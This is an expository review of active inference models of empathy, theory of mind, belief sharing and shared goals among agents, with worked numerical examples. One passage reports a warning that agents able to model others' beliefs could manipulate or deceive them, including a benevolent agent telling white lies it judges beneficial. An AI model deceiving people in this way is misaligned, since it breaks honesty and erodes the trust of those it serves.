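# Active inference accounts of empathy, shared goals and caring about others' free energy

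## How active inference agents perceive, prefer and choose

Active inference is a mathematical framework that describes how a living thing or a machine perceives its surroundings and decides what to do, treating both as prediction. An agent has a model of how the world produces its sensations. It perceives by adjusting its beliefs until they explain what it senses, and it acts to bring about the sensations it prefers. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed the framework since the mid-2000s, building on Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century idea that perception is unconscious inference and on statistical methods that Geoffrey Hinton and others brought into machine learning. Researchers use it to model human choices, psychiatric conditions and robots.

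Several groups have since used the same equations to describe empathy, cooperation and care for others. Their models differ mostly in where they put the other agent in those equations, and readers need to understand the single-agent scheme to follow the differences.

Friston also defends the free energy principle, the much broader thesis that anything that keeps a stable boundary with its surroundings behaves as if it minimized free energy. Critics object that any behaviour would fit this description. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2025) separates active inference from the principle, so an engineer can build an active inference agent without taking a view on the principle.

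### Beliefs and surprise

Take first an agent that only watches. Let s stand for a hidden state of the world and o for an observation. The agent's generative model is a joint probability over both:

P(o, s) = P(o|s) P(s)

P(s) is how probable the agent takes each state to be before it looks, and P(o|s) is how probable each observation would be if that state held. Suppose the agent is about to look at a pavement. It gives rain a probability of 0.3, and it expects a wet pavement with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.2 otherwise. Adding up the two ways of getting a wet pavement gives P(o) = 0.41. This total is the model evidence, and surprise is its negative logarithm:

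surprise = −ln P(o)

For this agent, a wet pavement has a surprise of 0.89 and a dry one 0.53. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that surprise, in this technical sense, measures how unusual something is under a probability distribution and does not imply that the agent feels surprised.

With two states the sum is trivial. With a realistic number of states it is intractable, so the agent needs a quantity it can compute instead. That quantity is variational free energy:

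F = Σₛ Q(s) [ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

Here Q(s) is the agent's current belief about the hidden state, which it is free to adjust, and Σₛ is a sum over all states. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, show why minimizing F makes sense by rewriting it as

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. P(s|o) is the exact answer given by Bayes' rule. F is therefore surprise plus a penalty for holding the wrong belief, so it can never fall below surprise. If the agent sees the wet pavement but keeps its probability of rain at 0.3, its free energy is 1.16. If it moves to the Bayesian answer, about 0.66, free energy drops to 0.89, the lowest value that changing its belief can achieve.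 To reduce free energy further, the agent must act to get a different observation.

### Preferences in place of rewards

An agent that acts needs a model of how its actions change things. The standard discrete version is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which time moves in steps and the agent sees the state of the world only through its observations. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which applies active inference to visual decision-making, gives the minimum that a modeller has to specify. Besides the lists of possible states and observations, there are four arrays of numbers:

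- A, the likelihood, holds P(o|s), the probability of each observation in each state.
- B, the transitions, holds the probability of each next state given the present state and the action taken.
- C holds the agent's preferences over outcomes.
- D holds its initial beliefs about the state, before any observation.

*As One and Many* (2024), a simulation study of groups that behave like single agents, adds a fifth array, E, for habits.

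The designer of an active inference agent specifies its preferences, C, as a probability distribution over outcomes, P(o|C), and the agent prefers the outcomes that this distribution makes most probable. In reinforcement learning, the main rival approach, the designer instead gives the agent a reward, which is a number to maximize. The idea of treating preferences as probabilities comes from biology. An animal has to keep its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, so a model in which it expects to stay within those limits also describes what it needs. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes preferences this way, as built in rather than learned, but concedes that in simulations they work much like a hand-made reward function.

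Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that specifying the preference distribution is effectively designing a reward function. They seem to be right, since rewards can be converted into preferences. Da Costa and colleagues do this by making the preferred probability of each outcome proportional to exp(βR), where R is its reward and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent favours rewarding outcomes. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and the other 0, a β of about 1.39 gives preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. Calling rewards "preferences" therefore changes nothing on its own, and what matters is how the agent uses the distribution.

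Researchers disagree about whether preferences belong in an agent's generative model. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the preference distribution separate from the generative model, as many simulations do. Kiefer holds that this separation is not fundamental to the theory and that a single model can serve for both prediction and preference. The question matters for empathy because, if preferences are part of an agent's model of the world, anyone who learns that model also learns what the agent wants.

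### Scoring a plan

Variational free energy needs an observation, and the future has not supplied one yet. So the agent takes each policy it could follow (a policy, written π, is a sequence of actions in this literature) and forecasts where it would lead, running D forward through B and reading off the likely observations with A. It then scores the forecast by its expected free energy:

G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C)] + Σₛ Q(s|π) H[P(o|s)]

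Q(o|π) and Q(s|π) are the observations and states the agent predicts under the policy, and H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a distribution. A policy with a lower score is better. The left-hand term, risk, is how far the agent's predictions are from its preferences. The right-hand term, ambiguity, is high when the policy leads to states in which observations are unreliable.

The agent turns scores into choices with a softmax function, which gives better-scoring policies a higher probability:

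P(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′))

The sum runs over all available policies π′, and γ is the precision. At γ = 0 the agent picks a policy at random, and as γ grows it picks the best-scoring policy more reliably.

van Oostrum and colleagues run these formulas through a small maze. A reward waits in one of two arms and a loss in the other, a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which is which, and an agent that enters an arm has to stay there. The agent has two moves. Its first move is to the cue with probability 0.30, against 0.27 for either arm, although the cue itself pays nothing. Once the cue has pointed right, the agent goes right with probability 0.52 and left with 0.08. The margins are thin because the example has no precision parameter, which amounts to setting γ at 1, but the order is what one would hope for: find out, then act.

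### Matching a distribution is not maximizing a payoff

Risk behaves in a way that newcomers seldom expect, and two outcomes are enough to show it. Suppose an agent prefers warm to cold with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and always sees which of the two it has got. A is then an identity matrix, which, as *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) notes, makes observations and states the same thing. Ambiguity disappears and only the divergence is left:

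G(π) = Σₒ Q(o|π) ln [Q(o|π) / P(o|C)]

A policy that predicts warm with probability 0.9 and cold with 0.1 scores 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), which comes to 0.106 − 0.069, or about 0.037. Da Costa and colleagues split this score into the expected surprise of the outcomes under the agent's preferences, minus the entropy of the forecast. Here is that split for four policies:

| Predicted warm / cold | Expected surprise | Entropy | Score G |
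|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.362 | 0.325 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |

The best policy delivers warmth exactly 80% of the time. Guaranteed warmth and a coin flip score equally badly (both ln 1.25). An agent that maximized a payoff would instead rank guaranteed warmth first and the coin flip last, whatever numbers it attached to warm and cold, as long as warm got the higher one.

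Raising the precision, γ, does not break the tie between the coin flip and the guarantee. An agent with γ = 1 picks the 0.9/0.1 policy with a probability of about 0.38, and the coin flip and the guarantee with about 0.31 each. At γ = 16, the value *As One and Many* uses in its simulations, the agent picks the 0.9/0.1 policy 91% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two.

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) treat this as a choice between two kinds of objective. An agent can steer towards the peak of its desired distribution, which is ordinary utility maximization, or try to reproduce the whole distribution. They link the second objective to a well-known habit in psychology. When one option rewards people 90% of the time and another 10%, they often pick the worse one about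 a tenth of the time, whereas a maximizer never would. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration might be useful in a changing world, though it reduces reward in a simple and stable one.

Sharper preferences shrink the difference. At 0.99 and 0.01, the guarantee scores 0.010, the 0.9/0.1 policy 0.144 and the coin flip 1.614, which is the same order the maximizer gives. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, for fully observed states, any action sequence that minimizes expected free energy also maximizes expected reward as β goes to infinity. But the standard scheme, which averages over all the ways a plan might continue, is certain to be optimal only when planning one step ahead. A recursive version called sophisticated inference, in which the agent assumes it will also choose well later, is optimal over any finite number of steps.

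The coin-flip problem also occurs in practice. Torresan and colleagues trained forty agents with different kinds of preferences to cross a three-by-three grid from corner to corner. Agents with intermediate goals and sharply peaked preferences all reached the far corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents that had only the final goal did worse, and around episode 50 of 200 their success rate fell sharply before it recovered. They had begun to give good scores to failing routes they had hardly tried. An agent's forecast of where such a route leads is vague, and a vague forecast is closer to a peaked preference than a confident forecast of ending up somewhere else.

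The same arithmetic applies when an agent uses this score for a second agent's preferences. If a friend has preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 over two outcomes, a helper who scored plans by risk alone would rate securing the outcome the friend wants and tossing a coin for it as equally good.

### Expected utility plus information gain

The same score has another reading, which many authors find more natural. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, sets it beside the risk and ambiguity form and states that the two are equivalent:

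G(π) = −E[ln P(o|C)] − E[KL(Q(s|o, π) ‖ Q(s|π))]

E is an average over the observations the agent predicts. The first average is expected utility, with the log of each observation's preferred probability as its payoff. The second is information gain, which is how much the agent expects the next observation to change its beliefs about the state. Minimizing G maximizes their sum.

The table for the warm and cold example already contains both parts, expected utility and information gain. Expected surprise is expected utility with its sign reversed. Entropy is information gain here, because the agent observes the outcome directly, which removes all its uncertainty about it. The coin flip makes up for its poor utility with 0.693 units of information, though the agent learns only how the coin fell. In the maze, information gain is useful because it sends the agent to the cue.

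This kind of curiosity depends on the model. Corva describes a proof by Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries that agents with linear dynamics and fixed Gaussian noise get no exploratory drive from the full expected free energy. Corva restores the drive by letting the sensor's noise depend on the state, so that some actions lead the agent to states where its observations are less noisy.

"Expected free energy" also has more than one definition. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) distinguishes four formulations in the literature, some of which define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. With preferences over hidden states, the two readings are no longer equal. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) show in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that the negative of risk plus ambiguity is then a cautious bound, never more than expected utility plus information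 gain. Kenny does without expected free energy and derives perception and action from a single divergence. So a proposal that one agent should lower another's expected free energy is incomplete unless it specifies which formula it uses.

### Three facets of empathy, and five places for a second agent

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three facets of empathy, drawn from cognitive science. Cognitive empathy is working out what another is thinking, and is close to theory of mind. Affective empathy is resonating with what the other feels. Empathic concern is the desire to promote the other's wellbeing. The paper cites evidence that these can occur separately, both in the brain and in behaviour. This also happens in everyday life, where a swindler may understand a victim's thinking but feel no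 concern, and a nurse may work hard for a patient without sharing the patient's pain.

The formulas show why an agent can understand another without caring about it. An agent that predicts its neighbour well has lower free energy and can plan better, but it plans for the outcomes in its own C. Albarracin and colleagues argue that earlier active inference work on theory of mind modelled what another agent would do but left out whether the modelling agent valued that agent's outcomes.

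An active inference model can include a second agent in five places. The most obvious is the first agent's beliefs. The agent infers what the other believes and will do next, and in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) it plans by alternating between its own possible actions and the other's. Second, several agents may hold expectations in common, for which *As One and Many* reports the term "shared protentions", after the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Third, the agent may have a measure of the other's wellbeing, as when Da Costa and colleagues sketch machines that act cautiously to minimize the ill-being of others. Fourth, the agent's own objective can include the other's expected free energy, as Albarracin and colleagues propose. Fifth, the other's condition can be one of the states the agent regulates, so that someone else's hunger disturbs a quantity the agent already works to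 keep within bounds.

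## Inferring what another agent believes and wants

An active inference agent can treat another agent's mind as a hidden state, just as it can treat rain as the hidden cause of wet pavement. It never observes the other's beliefs or preferences, but it can infer them from the other's actions if it has a model of how beliefs and preferences produce actions. Active inference provides such a model by assuming that the other agent also scores its policies by expected free energy and picks the better-scoring ones more often.

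### Working backwards from behaviour

Let m stand for a hypothesis about the other agent, covering both what it believes and what it prefers. The observing agent works out how the other would score each action a if m were true, and turns the scores into probabilities with the same softmax it uses for its own policies:

P(a|m) ∝ exp(−γGₘ(a))

After watching the other act, it updates by Bayes' rule, which favours the hypotheses that made the observed action probable:

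P(m|a) ∝ P(a|m) P(m)

It then predicts the next action by averaging over the hypotheses, each weighted by its new probability:

P(next action|a) = Σₘ P(next action|m) P(m|a)

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) writes the same average as an integral over the other agent's internal state. This kind of inference does not depend on free energy in particular. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) inverts the same kind of softmax but scores actions by the cost of reaching a goal. Da Costa and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on aligned agents, note that the observer could assume any objective. They add that computational psychiatry researchers already do this routinely when they look for the generative model that best explains a patient's choices.

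Suppose a friend is choosing between two doors. One leads to a room that is warm with probability 0.9, the other to a room that is cold with probability 0.9. The observer initially thinks the friend is equally likely to prefer warm to cold by 0.8 to 0.2 or the other way round. For a friend who likes warmth, the warm door scores 0.037 and the cold door 1.146, so with γ at 1 they take the warm door with probability 0.75. Seeing the friend take the warm door once raises the observer's probability that the friend likes warmth from 0.5 to 0.75. Seeing the same choice again raises it to 0.90, and the observer then expects the friend to choose the warm door next time with probability 0.70.

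The result depends heavily on γ. At γ = 16, a single choice would be almost conclusive, so an observer who overestimates how reliably people pick their best option will infer far too much from one action.

The inference also depends on knowing what the friend believes about the doors. If the observer thinks there is an even chance that the friend has the two doors mixed up, seeing the friend take the warm door doesn't show whether they prefer warmth or cold, and the observer's probability for each stays at 0.5. Watching whether the friend turns back at the threshold would help. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* handles the problem by inferring goals and beliefs together from a whole sequence of actions, with each belief tied to the state of the world at that moment.

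Simulated agents have mostly inferred something simpler than a full set of beliefs and preferences. An early example is *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (Moutoussis, Trujillo-Barreto and colleagues, 2014), in which an agent played 32 rounds of a trust game while inferring whether its partner was prosocial or antisocial. If both cooperated, each earned 26 units. If only the agent cooperated, it earned 10 and the partner 42. The partner was antisocial, and the agent became confident of this in about ten rounds. Because its preferences favoured cooperation more strongly with a prosocial partner, it then cooperated less, but it did not stop altogether.

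*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) gives each agent a separate belief about every opponent in two- and three-player games. Earlier models had put all the players' moves into one joint state. But each belief covers only how likely the opponent is to cooperate, not the reasons for its behaviour.

In Albarracin and colleagues' model, the agent keeps many guesses about its partner and, after each of the partner's moves, gives more weight to the guesses that predicted it (particle filtering). Each guess is a set of four numbers: the partner's general bias towards cooperating, its tendency to reciprocate, its precision, and how much weight it gives to other agents' payoffs. When the guesses conflict, the agent relies on a simpler assumption, that the partner responds to the agent's past behaviour by pursuing its own payoff.

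The agent cannot learn from behaviour alone whether its partner gives weight to others' payoffs or is just inclined to cooperate. This is because the formula for the partner's probability of cooperating adds the general bias to five times the weight on others' payoffs. A partner with a bias one unit higher and a weight 0.2 lower would get the same predictions in every round. If the agent's beliefs favour one explanation, that comes from the guesses it started with.

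### "You are like me"

Two agents that model each other face a regress. To predict you, I need a model of you, which has to include your model of me, which includes my model of you, and so on. In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith (2015) argue that the regress disappears if the two agents are built alike and each explains the other's behaviour the way it explains its own. Neither agent then needs a second model, because it can infer what state would make it behave as the other does and attribute that state to the other.

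They demonstrate this with two simulated songbirds. Both birds have the same model of song, in which a slow process switches a faster one on and off to produce bursts of chirps. The birds take turns, singing for two seconds and listening for two. While a bird sings, it has to lower the precision it assigns to what it hears, because the slight delay in hearing its own voice would otherwise disrupt its singing. The birds' songs drift apart when they can't hear each other, but synchronize almost at once when they can. The listener adjusts its hidden states until they explain what it hears. Because the singer has the same model, the listener can use those states to continue the song itself.

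Friston and Frith say that the simulation worked only because both birds had the same generative model. In a companion paper, *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, they propose that agents can come to share a model through learning. Da Costa and colleagues agree that assuming "you are like me" makes inference much simpler, since I can use my model of myself to model you.

If this assumption is false, the observer in the door example can misread the friend's choices. Suppose the observer likes warmth, assumes the friend does too, and sees the friend walk through the cold door several times. The observer has ruled out the correct explanation, that the friend prefers the cold, so the best one left is that the friend has the doors mixed up. Each choice of the cold door would make the observer more confident of this, because it is more likely if the friend is confused than if the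 friend knows which door is which. An observer who wanted to help might then point the friend to the warm room.

Letting the preferences vary would fix this case, but it would not be enough if the other agent divided up the world differently, for instance if it could not perceive temperature. Da Costa and colleagues say that the observer would then have to learn the structure of the other's model as well as the numbers in it, which they suggest might matter for an AI teacher and its pupil. They also say that active inference agents able to do this have yet to be developed.

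### Planning through another agent's beliefs

In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya and colleagues try to avoid assuming that agents share a model. Their agent keeps separate beliefs about its own state (such as its location), the world, the other agent's state, and what the other agent believes about the world. If it has seen someone eat an apple while the other agent was away, it can represent both that the apple is gone and that the other agent still expects to find it.

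The agent plans by building a tree of possible futures, in which its own moves alternate with the other's:

1. It works out what the other would probably do, given the beliefs and goals it attributes to the other, and how each action would change the other's beliefs.
2. For each of those actions, it updates its own beliefs about the world and scores its own possible actions.
3. For each pair of actions, it predicts what the other would observe. Here it combines the other's location with its own beliefs about the world, since what the other will see depends on what is there and not on what the other expects.
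4. It predicts its own observations and updates its beliefs about both agents.
5. It passes the scores back to the start of the tree, averages over what the other might do, and chooses an action.

To look further ahead, it repeats the steps from the end of each branch, dropping unlikely branches to keep the tree manageable.

Pitliya and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid. In one task, two agents start in opposite corners and have to swap places. The shortest route for both runs through the centre, and if they try to enter the same cell, they get stuck permanently. Pitliya and colleagues compared a pair of ordinary agents with a pair in which only one agent had theory of mind. The ordinary agents used sophisticated inference and could see each other, but both headed for the centre and got stuck. In the other pair, the agent with theory of mind predicted that its partner would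 take the centre and went round.

In the other task, the agents look for apples, which appear in the top and bottom rows with a probability of 25% per time step. Both know of an apple in the bottom right corner and start at the same distance from it, but only one can eat it. Two agents without theory of mind both went for that apple, so one wasted the trip. With theory of mind, red expected purple to go there and moved left with a probability of 0.95 to explore another cell. Each agent then found an apple to eat.

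These results show that the method can work, but they give little evidence of how well it works. Pitliya and colleagues report illustrative runs without averages over repeated trials, and they list a statistical comparison as future work. The comparison agents were also easy to outperform. In the swapping task, they expected the other agent to choose at random among its valid moves, so an agent that had learned the other's usual route might have done as well as one that reasoned about the other's beliefs.

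The most important limit is that red did not have to infer what purple wanted, because Pitliya and colleagues gave it purple's goals and a fixed model of how purple works. So the simulations test how an agent plans with a model of another agent, but only partly test how it acquires that model. They do not show what happens when the model is wrong or when the two agents' goals conflict. The planning tree also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

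### Being told what another agent believes

When agents can communicate, one can share its beliefs directly, and the other can treat the message as another observation instead of inferring those beliefs from behaviour. *Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) simulates this with agents that search a network of locations for an object. An agent at the right location sees the object with probability 0.8, and an agent at a wrong location mistakenly sees it with probability 0.2.

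If an agent sends its current belief about where the object is, the message includes everything the sender believed before looking. A receiver that already believed the same thing then counts that belief twice. For example, two agents that have not looked might each give a probability of 0.6 to the object being in place A rather than place B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If each treats the other's belief as independent evidence, it multiplies the two odds and moves to 0.69. Their probabilities rise to 0.84 after a second exchange and 0.96 after a third.

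Çatal and colleagues produced this echo chamber by giving two agents a slight initial belief in the same two locations and restricting their movement so that they could not gather evidence about the object. The agents' confidence rose anyway. In a related simulation, four agents began with a strong belief in one location. All four eventually went there but still could not rule it out. This is because failing to see the object there divides an agent's odds by four, but if its three partners each hold and send odds of 99 to 1, their messages multiply its odds by 99 three times. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt, since the agent discounts what it can see for itself.

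They fix this by having agents send only the likelihood, meaning how probable the sender's latest observation would be for each possible location of the object. Two agents that have made no observations then have nothing to send, and their beliefs stay at 0.6. An agent that looks and finds nothing sends a message that divides the receiver's odds by four, as if the receiver had looked. With this change, both problems disappeared from the simulations that had produced them.

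The remedy made little difference on ordinary searches, however. Çatal and colleagues ran every combination of starting points and object locations five times. Agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared their full beliefs, and both did better than agents that did not communicate. The errors spread when the designers had given the agents a shared belief at the start. Such cases may be common among agents that have worked together for a long time or learned from the same source, but Çatal and colleagues did not measure how common they are.

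Both forms of sharing also require the agents' models to be similar enough for one agent to use the other's numbers, a restriction Pitliya and colleagues wanted to avoid. Both also assume that senders are honest, and Çatal and colleagues leave lying, and how much to discount an untrusted sender, to later research.

### Using one's own body to read another's

Bodily states such as cold, hunger and pain drive much of people's behaviour. In *The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind*, Ondobaka, Kilner and Friston (2017) propose that people infer these states in others using the same model they use for their own bodies. Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, including heart rate, temperature and hunger. In active inference, the brain predicts these signals just as it predicts sights and sounds, and regulates the body to keep the predictions true.

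Their example is seeing someone shiver. The observer's model links being cold to an inner feeling, to shivering, and to wanting to go indoors. Because the model also predicts what shivering looks like, seeing it makes "cold" the best explanation, and the observer can then infer that the other person wants to go inside. The observer may also start to feel cold. To avoid shivering too, it has to turn down the precision of its own bodily signals, as the songbird turns down its hearing when it sings.

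Ondobaka and colleagues explain why the assumption that "you are like me" is harder to apply to bodily states than to movement. People can easily match the sight of someone else's reaching arm to the feeling of reaching because they can see their own arms move, but they cannot see their own pupils dilate. Many bodily states have no visible sign, and people feel their own only vaguely. Ondobaka and colleagues therefore suggest that people have to learn from others how visible signs relate to inner states, probably early in life as they form attachments.

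The paper contains no simulation or new experiment, but it suggests some tests. One is to show people conflicting cues, such as a gentle touch from someone whose hair is standing on end, and see whether the movement outweighs the bodily signs. Another is to vary visible and bodily cues independently during brain imaging. The theory predicts that the two will interact only in higher-level regions such as the insula and the prefrontal cortex.

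As behavioural evidence, Ondobaka and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Cook, Brewer, Shah and Bird, which they say links recognising other people's facial expressions to the ability to report one's own interoceptive states. The study's title suggests it was about alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. This is related to sensing one's body but distinct from it.

Research on interoception has given mixed results. Many studies measure it by asking people to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. *Interoception*, a critical review, points out that people's beliefs about their heart rate strongly influence their answers, and that large meta-analyses find no relationship between task scores and the measures that should, in theory, correlate with them. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* used questionnaires instead.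 People who rated their interoception as more accurate scored higher on cognitive empathy, even after controlling for alexithymia, but not on affective empathy. This fits the idea that interoception helps people understand others, though the result relies on people's beliefs about their own abilities.

Even a solid correlation would not establish the mechanism. *Interoception is associated with the impact of eye contact on spontaneous facial mimicry* describes the usual reasoning that people who sense their bodies well know their own feelings well and therefore understand other people's. It argues that this may be too simple, since social understanding also relies on other abilities, such as distinguishing oneself from others. Ondobaka and colleagues make the more specific claim that the observer uses its own bodily model to explain someone else's behaviour, which the correlations do not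 test.

### What the agent does with the answer

The fourth set of beliefs in Pitliya and colleagues' agent covers what the other agent believes about the world. A liar needs such beliefs, because a lie works by changing what the victim believes. Da Costa and colleagues count any agent with beliefs about another's mental state as capable of empathy, and they warn that competitors can use such beliefs to manipulate or deceive. They add that a benevolent agent might also deceive people if it judged that a white lie would do them good.

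The information gain term in expected free energy gives an agent a reason to ask others about their plans, however it intends to use the answers, so its curiosity about them does not show that it cares about them.

In the apple task, red left the known apple to purple because it expected to lose the race for it. This looked considerate, but Pitliya and colleagues score red's plans only by red's own preferences. If red had started a step closer, it could have gone straight to the apple under the same calculation, and purple's wasted trip would not have affected the score. Similarly, in Albarracin and colleagues' study of the prisoner's dilemma, agents that learned to predict their partners but gave no weight to their partners' payoffs almost never cooperated.

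## Sharing expectations about future states

If agents merely predict each other, they cooperate only when it happens to suit them both. They would cooperate more reliably if they expected the same future, since each acts to make its preferred predictions come true. If two people carrying a sofa both expect it to end up by the window, each will do their part to get it there.

A designer can build a shared expectation about future states into both agents, the agents can work it out by watching each other, or a custom can supply it to everyone at once. Researchers have simulated the first two cases, while accounts of the third rest mainly on argument.

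### Two birds with one song

Friston and Frith's simulated songbirds share an expectation because they have the same model of song. Once they can hear each other, their internal states match one for one by the end of the first turn. Friston and Frith compare this to the pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens saw synchronize through tiny movements of the beams they hung from.

The birds also predict what they will hear next. When Friston and Frith played a bird a song without its last chirps, the bird briefly perceived a chirp when the next one was due, though at too low a pitch. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston use this kind of expectation to explain turn-taking in their 2022 textbook, which is quoted at length in a review with the same title, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. A bird that hears the song it predicts has no error to correct, so it stays quiet.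 If its partner stops, the silence creates a prediction error, which the bird removes by singing the next part itself. In the original simulation, Friston and Frith fixed the turns in advance.

Friston and Frith argue that the song belongs to neither bird. The hidden states in each bird's model describe the song, whoever is singing, and only the precision settings indicate whose turn it is. The duet is therefore a clear but easy case of a shared future. The birds have no goal except the song, so their interests cannot conflict, and a bird that takes over from a silent partner is correcting its own prediction error.

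Synchrony also doesn't show how much each agent adjusted. Friston and Frith give the example of their own conversations about free energy, which changed Frith's idea of it a lot and Friston's only a little. Two people who always agree may both be compromising, or one of them may always give in.

### Working out a joint goal by watching

Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, simulate agents that have to find a common goal. Two agents start on opposite sides of a maze with 21 locations, which has a red button on one side of its centre and a blue button on the other. They succeed only if they finish at the same button. The shortest route to either button takes three moves and runs through the centre, so an onlooker can't tell which button an agent is heading for until its last move. A longer route round the edge takes five moves, but the first move reveals the agent's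 goal.

Each agent has beliefs about its own location, its partner's location and the joint goal. There are four possible joint goals: both press red, both press blue, or they split in one of two ways. With 21 possible locations for each agent, this gives 21 × 21 × 4 = 1,764 combinations. An agent assumes that its partner moves efficiently towards its goal, so seeing the partner approach the red button makes "both red" more probable. Each agent plans for both of them but can carry out only its own half of the plan. At the end of each trial, it learns whether the pair succeeded.

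In the leaderless condition, both agents start by giving "both red" and "both blue" a probability of 0.5 each. They carry their beliefs over between trials, but Maisto and colleagues cap the probability of either goal at 0.7 at the start of each trial so that the agents can still change their minds. Over 100 runs, the agents' beliefs began close together because both were equally unsure, moved apart as the agents tried different goals, and came together again as the agents settled on one button. From then on, the pairs succeeded almost every time. When Maisto and colleagues switched one agent's goal partway through a run, the pair usually needed one or a few trials to agree again.

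To test whether the agents could learn from success and failure alone, Maisto and colleagues ran a version in which an agent could not infer its partner's goal from the partner's position. Success fell sharply, and the agents kept switching between buttons. Maisto and colleagues accept that giving more weight to the feedback might have helped, but with the settings they used, the agents reached agreement by watching each other.

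In the leader-follower condition, one agent knows that only "both red" will count as a success. This leader is sure that it should press red but considers the follower equally likely to press red or blue. The follower starts as unsure as the agents in the leaderless condition. In the early trials, the leader usually took the longer route, which required two extra moves but showed the follower where to go. Averaged over 100 runs, the long route had a very high probability for the first five trials, and the short route became more likely from about the tenth. Maisto and colleagues report that people in a similar task also take the direct route only when they think their partner is no longer unsure.

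The information gain in expected free energy normally rewards an agent for reducing its own uncertainty. Here it also gives the leader a reason to signal, because the joint goal is a single variable that covers both agents. The leader knows which button is right but not whether the follower will press it, so its uncertainty about the joint goal serves as an estimate of the follower's uncertainty. When Maisto and colleagues removed the information term from the score, leaders signalled much less and the pairs' success rate rose more slowly.

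Maisto and colleagues conclude that agents with shared representations behave in socially oriented ways without special incentives. This is true of the signalling, for which they added no separate reward. But the leader could not succeed alone, so it already had an incentive to get the follower to the red button, and it informs the follower for that reason.

### What the mathematics of shared protentions adds

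The songbirds have identical models, and in the leaderless condition the maze agents differ only in where they start. But people who pursue a goal together usually know different things. In *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024) try to define what such people have in common. Husserl used "protention" for the anticipation of the immediate future that is part of any experience, such as expecting the next note of a familiar tune without deliberately predicting it. Albarracin and colleagues locate protention in what an agent's model has already learned about how things usually go.

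They use two tools from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how parts combine into wholes. Polynomial functors describe an agent by listing the configurations it can adopt and what it could sense in each one. For example, a person with closed eyes does not expect to see anything. The standard scheme, by contrast, gives an agent the same list of possible observations whatever it is doing. Polynomial functors can also describe several agents together, so that each agent's model covers what all of them will do and how the world will respond to their combined actions.

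Albarracin and colleagues point out that nothing so far makes the agents' predictions compatible, so they use sheaves for this. A sheaf combines local pieces of information into a whole, provided the pieces agree wherever they overlap. For example, two walkers with maps of neighbouring districts can join them into one map if both show the same streets along the border. Similarly, if the agents' models fit together, the agents live in a shared world and may share protentions. Otherwise, they disagree about something, and sheaf theory has methods for bringing them closer to agreement.

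The proposal by Albarracin and colleagues gains generality because agents can share an expectation without having the same model, as long as they agree where their models overlap. But the researchers ran no simulations and analysed no data, and they say the proposal does not yet provide a specific testable model.

Agents can expect the same future without sharing a goal. A prisoner and a guard may both expect the cell door to lock at nine, but only the guard wants it locked. To share a goal, they would need matching preferences as well as matching forecasts.

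In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a 2022 white paper, Friston and colleagues set out a research programme for networks of people and artificial agents that exchange beliefs in a common language. They call the result "shared intelligence" and expect it to rest on shared narratives and goals. Any such network would have to deal with the echo chambers that Çatal and colleagues found when agents passed on their full beliefs.

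### Turning private goals down

People who work together usually have goals of their own besides the common one. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, give each agent both kinds and add a parameter that sets how much the private ones count. An agent's desires are a list of numbers, b*, one for each place it could be, and a higher number means a more attractive place. The rule is

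b\*(own) = b\*(shared) + (1 − γ) b\*(own private)

The agent applies the same rule to what it thinks its partner wants:

b\*(partner) = b\*(shared) + (1 − γ) b\*(partner private)

Here γ is the degree of goal alignment, and has nothing to do with the precision that the same letter stood for earlier. At γ = 0, private and shared goals count equally. At γ = 1, only shared goals count. (The paper's text misprints the value for shared goals only as γ = 0, but the equations and the simulation settings make the meaning clear.)

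Intermediate values of γ favour the shared goal more than one might expect, because the agent exponentiates these numbers to turn them into probabilities. Suppose the shared and private targets are both valued 4 units above every other cell. At γ = 0.5, the private target's advantage falls to 2 units, and the shared target is e², or about 7.4, times as attractive. At γ = 1, the private target is no more attractive than an empty cell.

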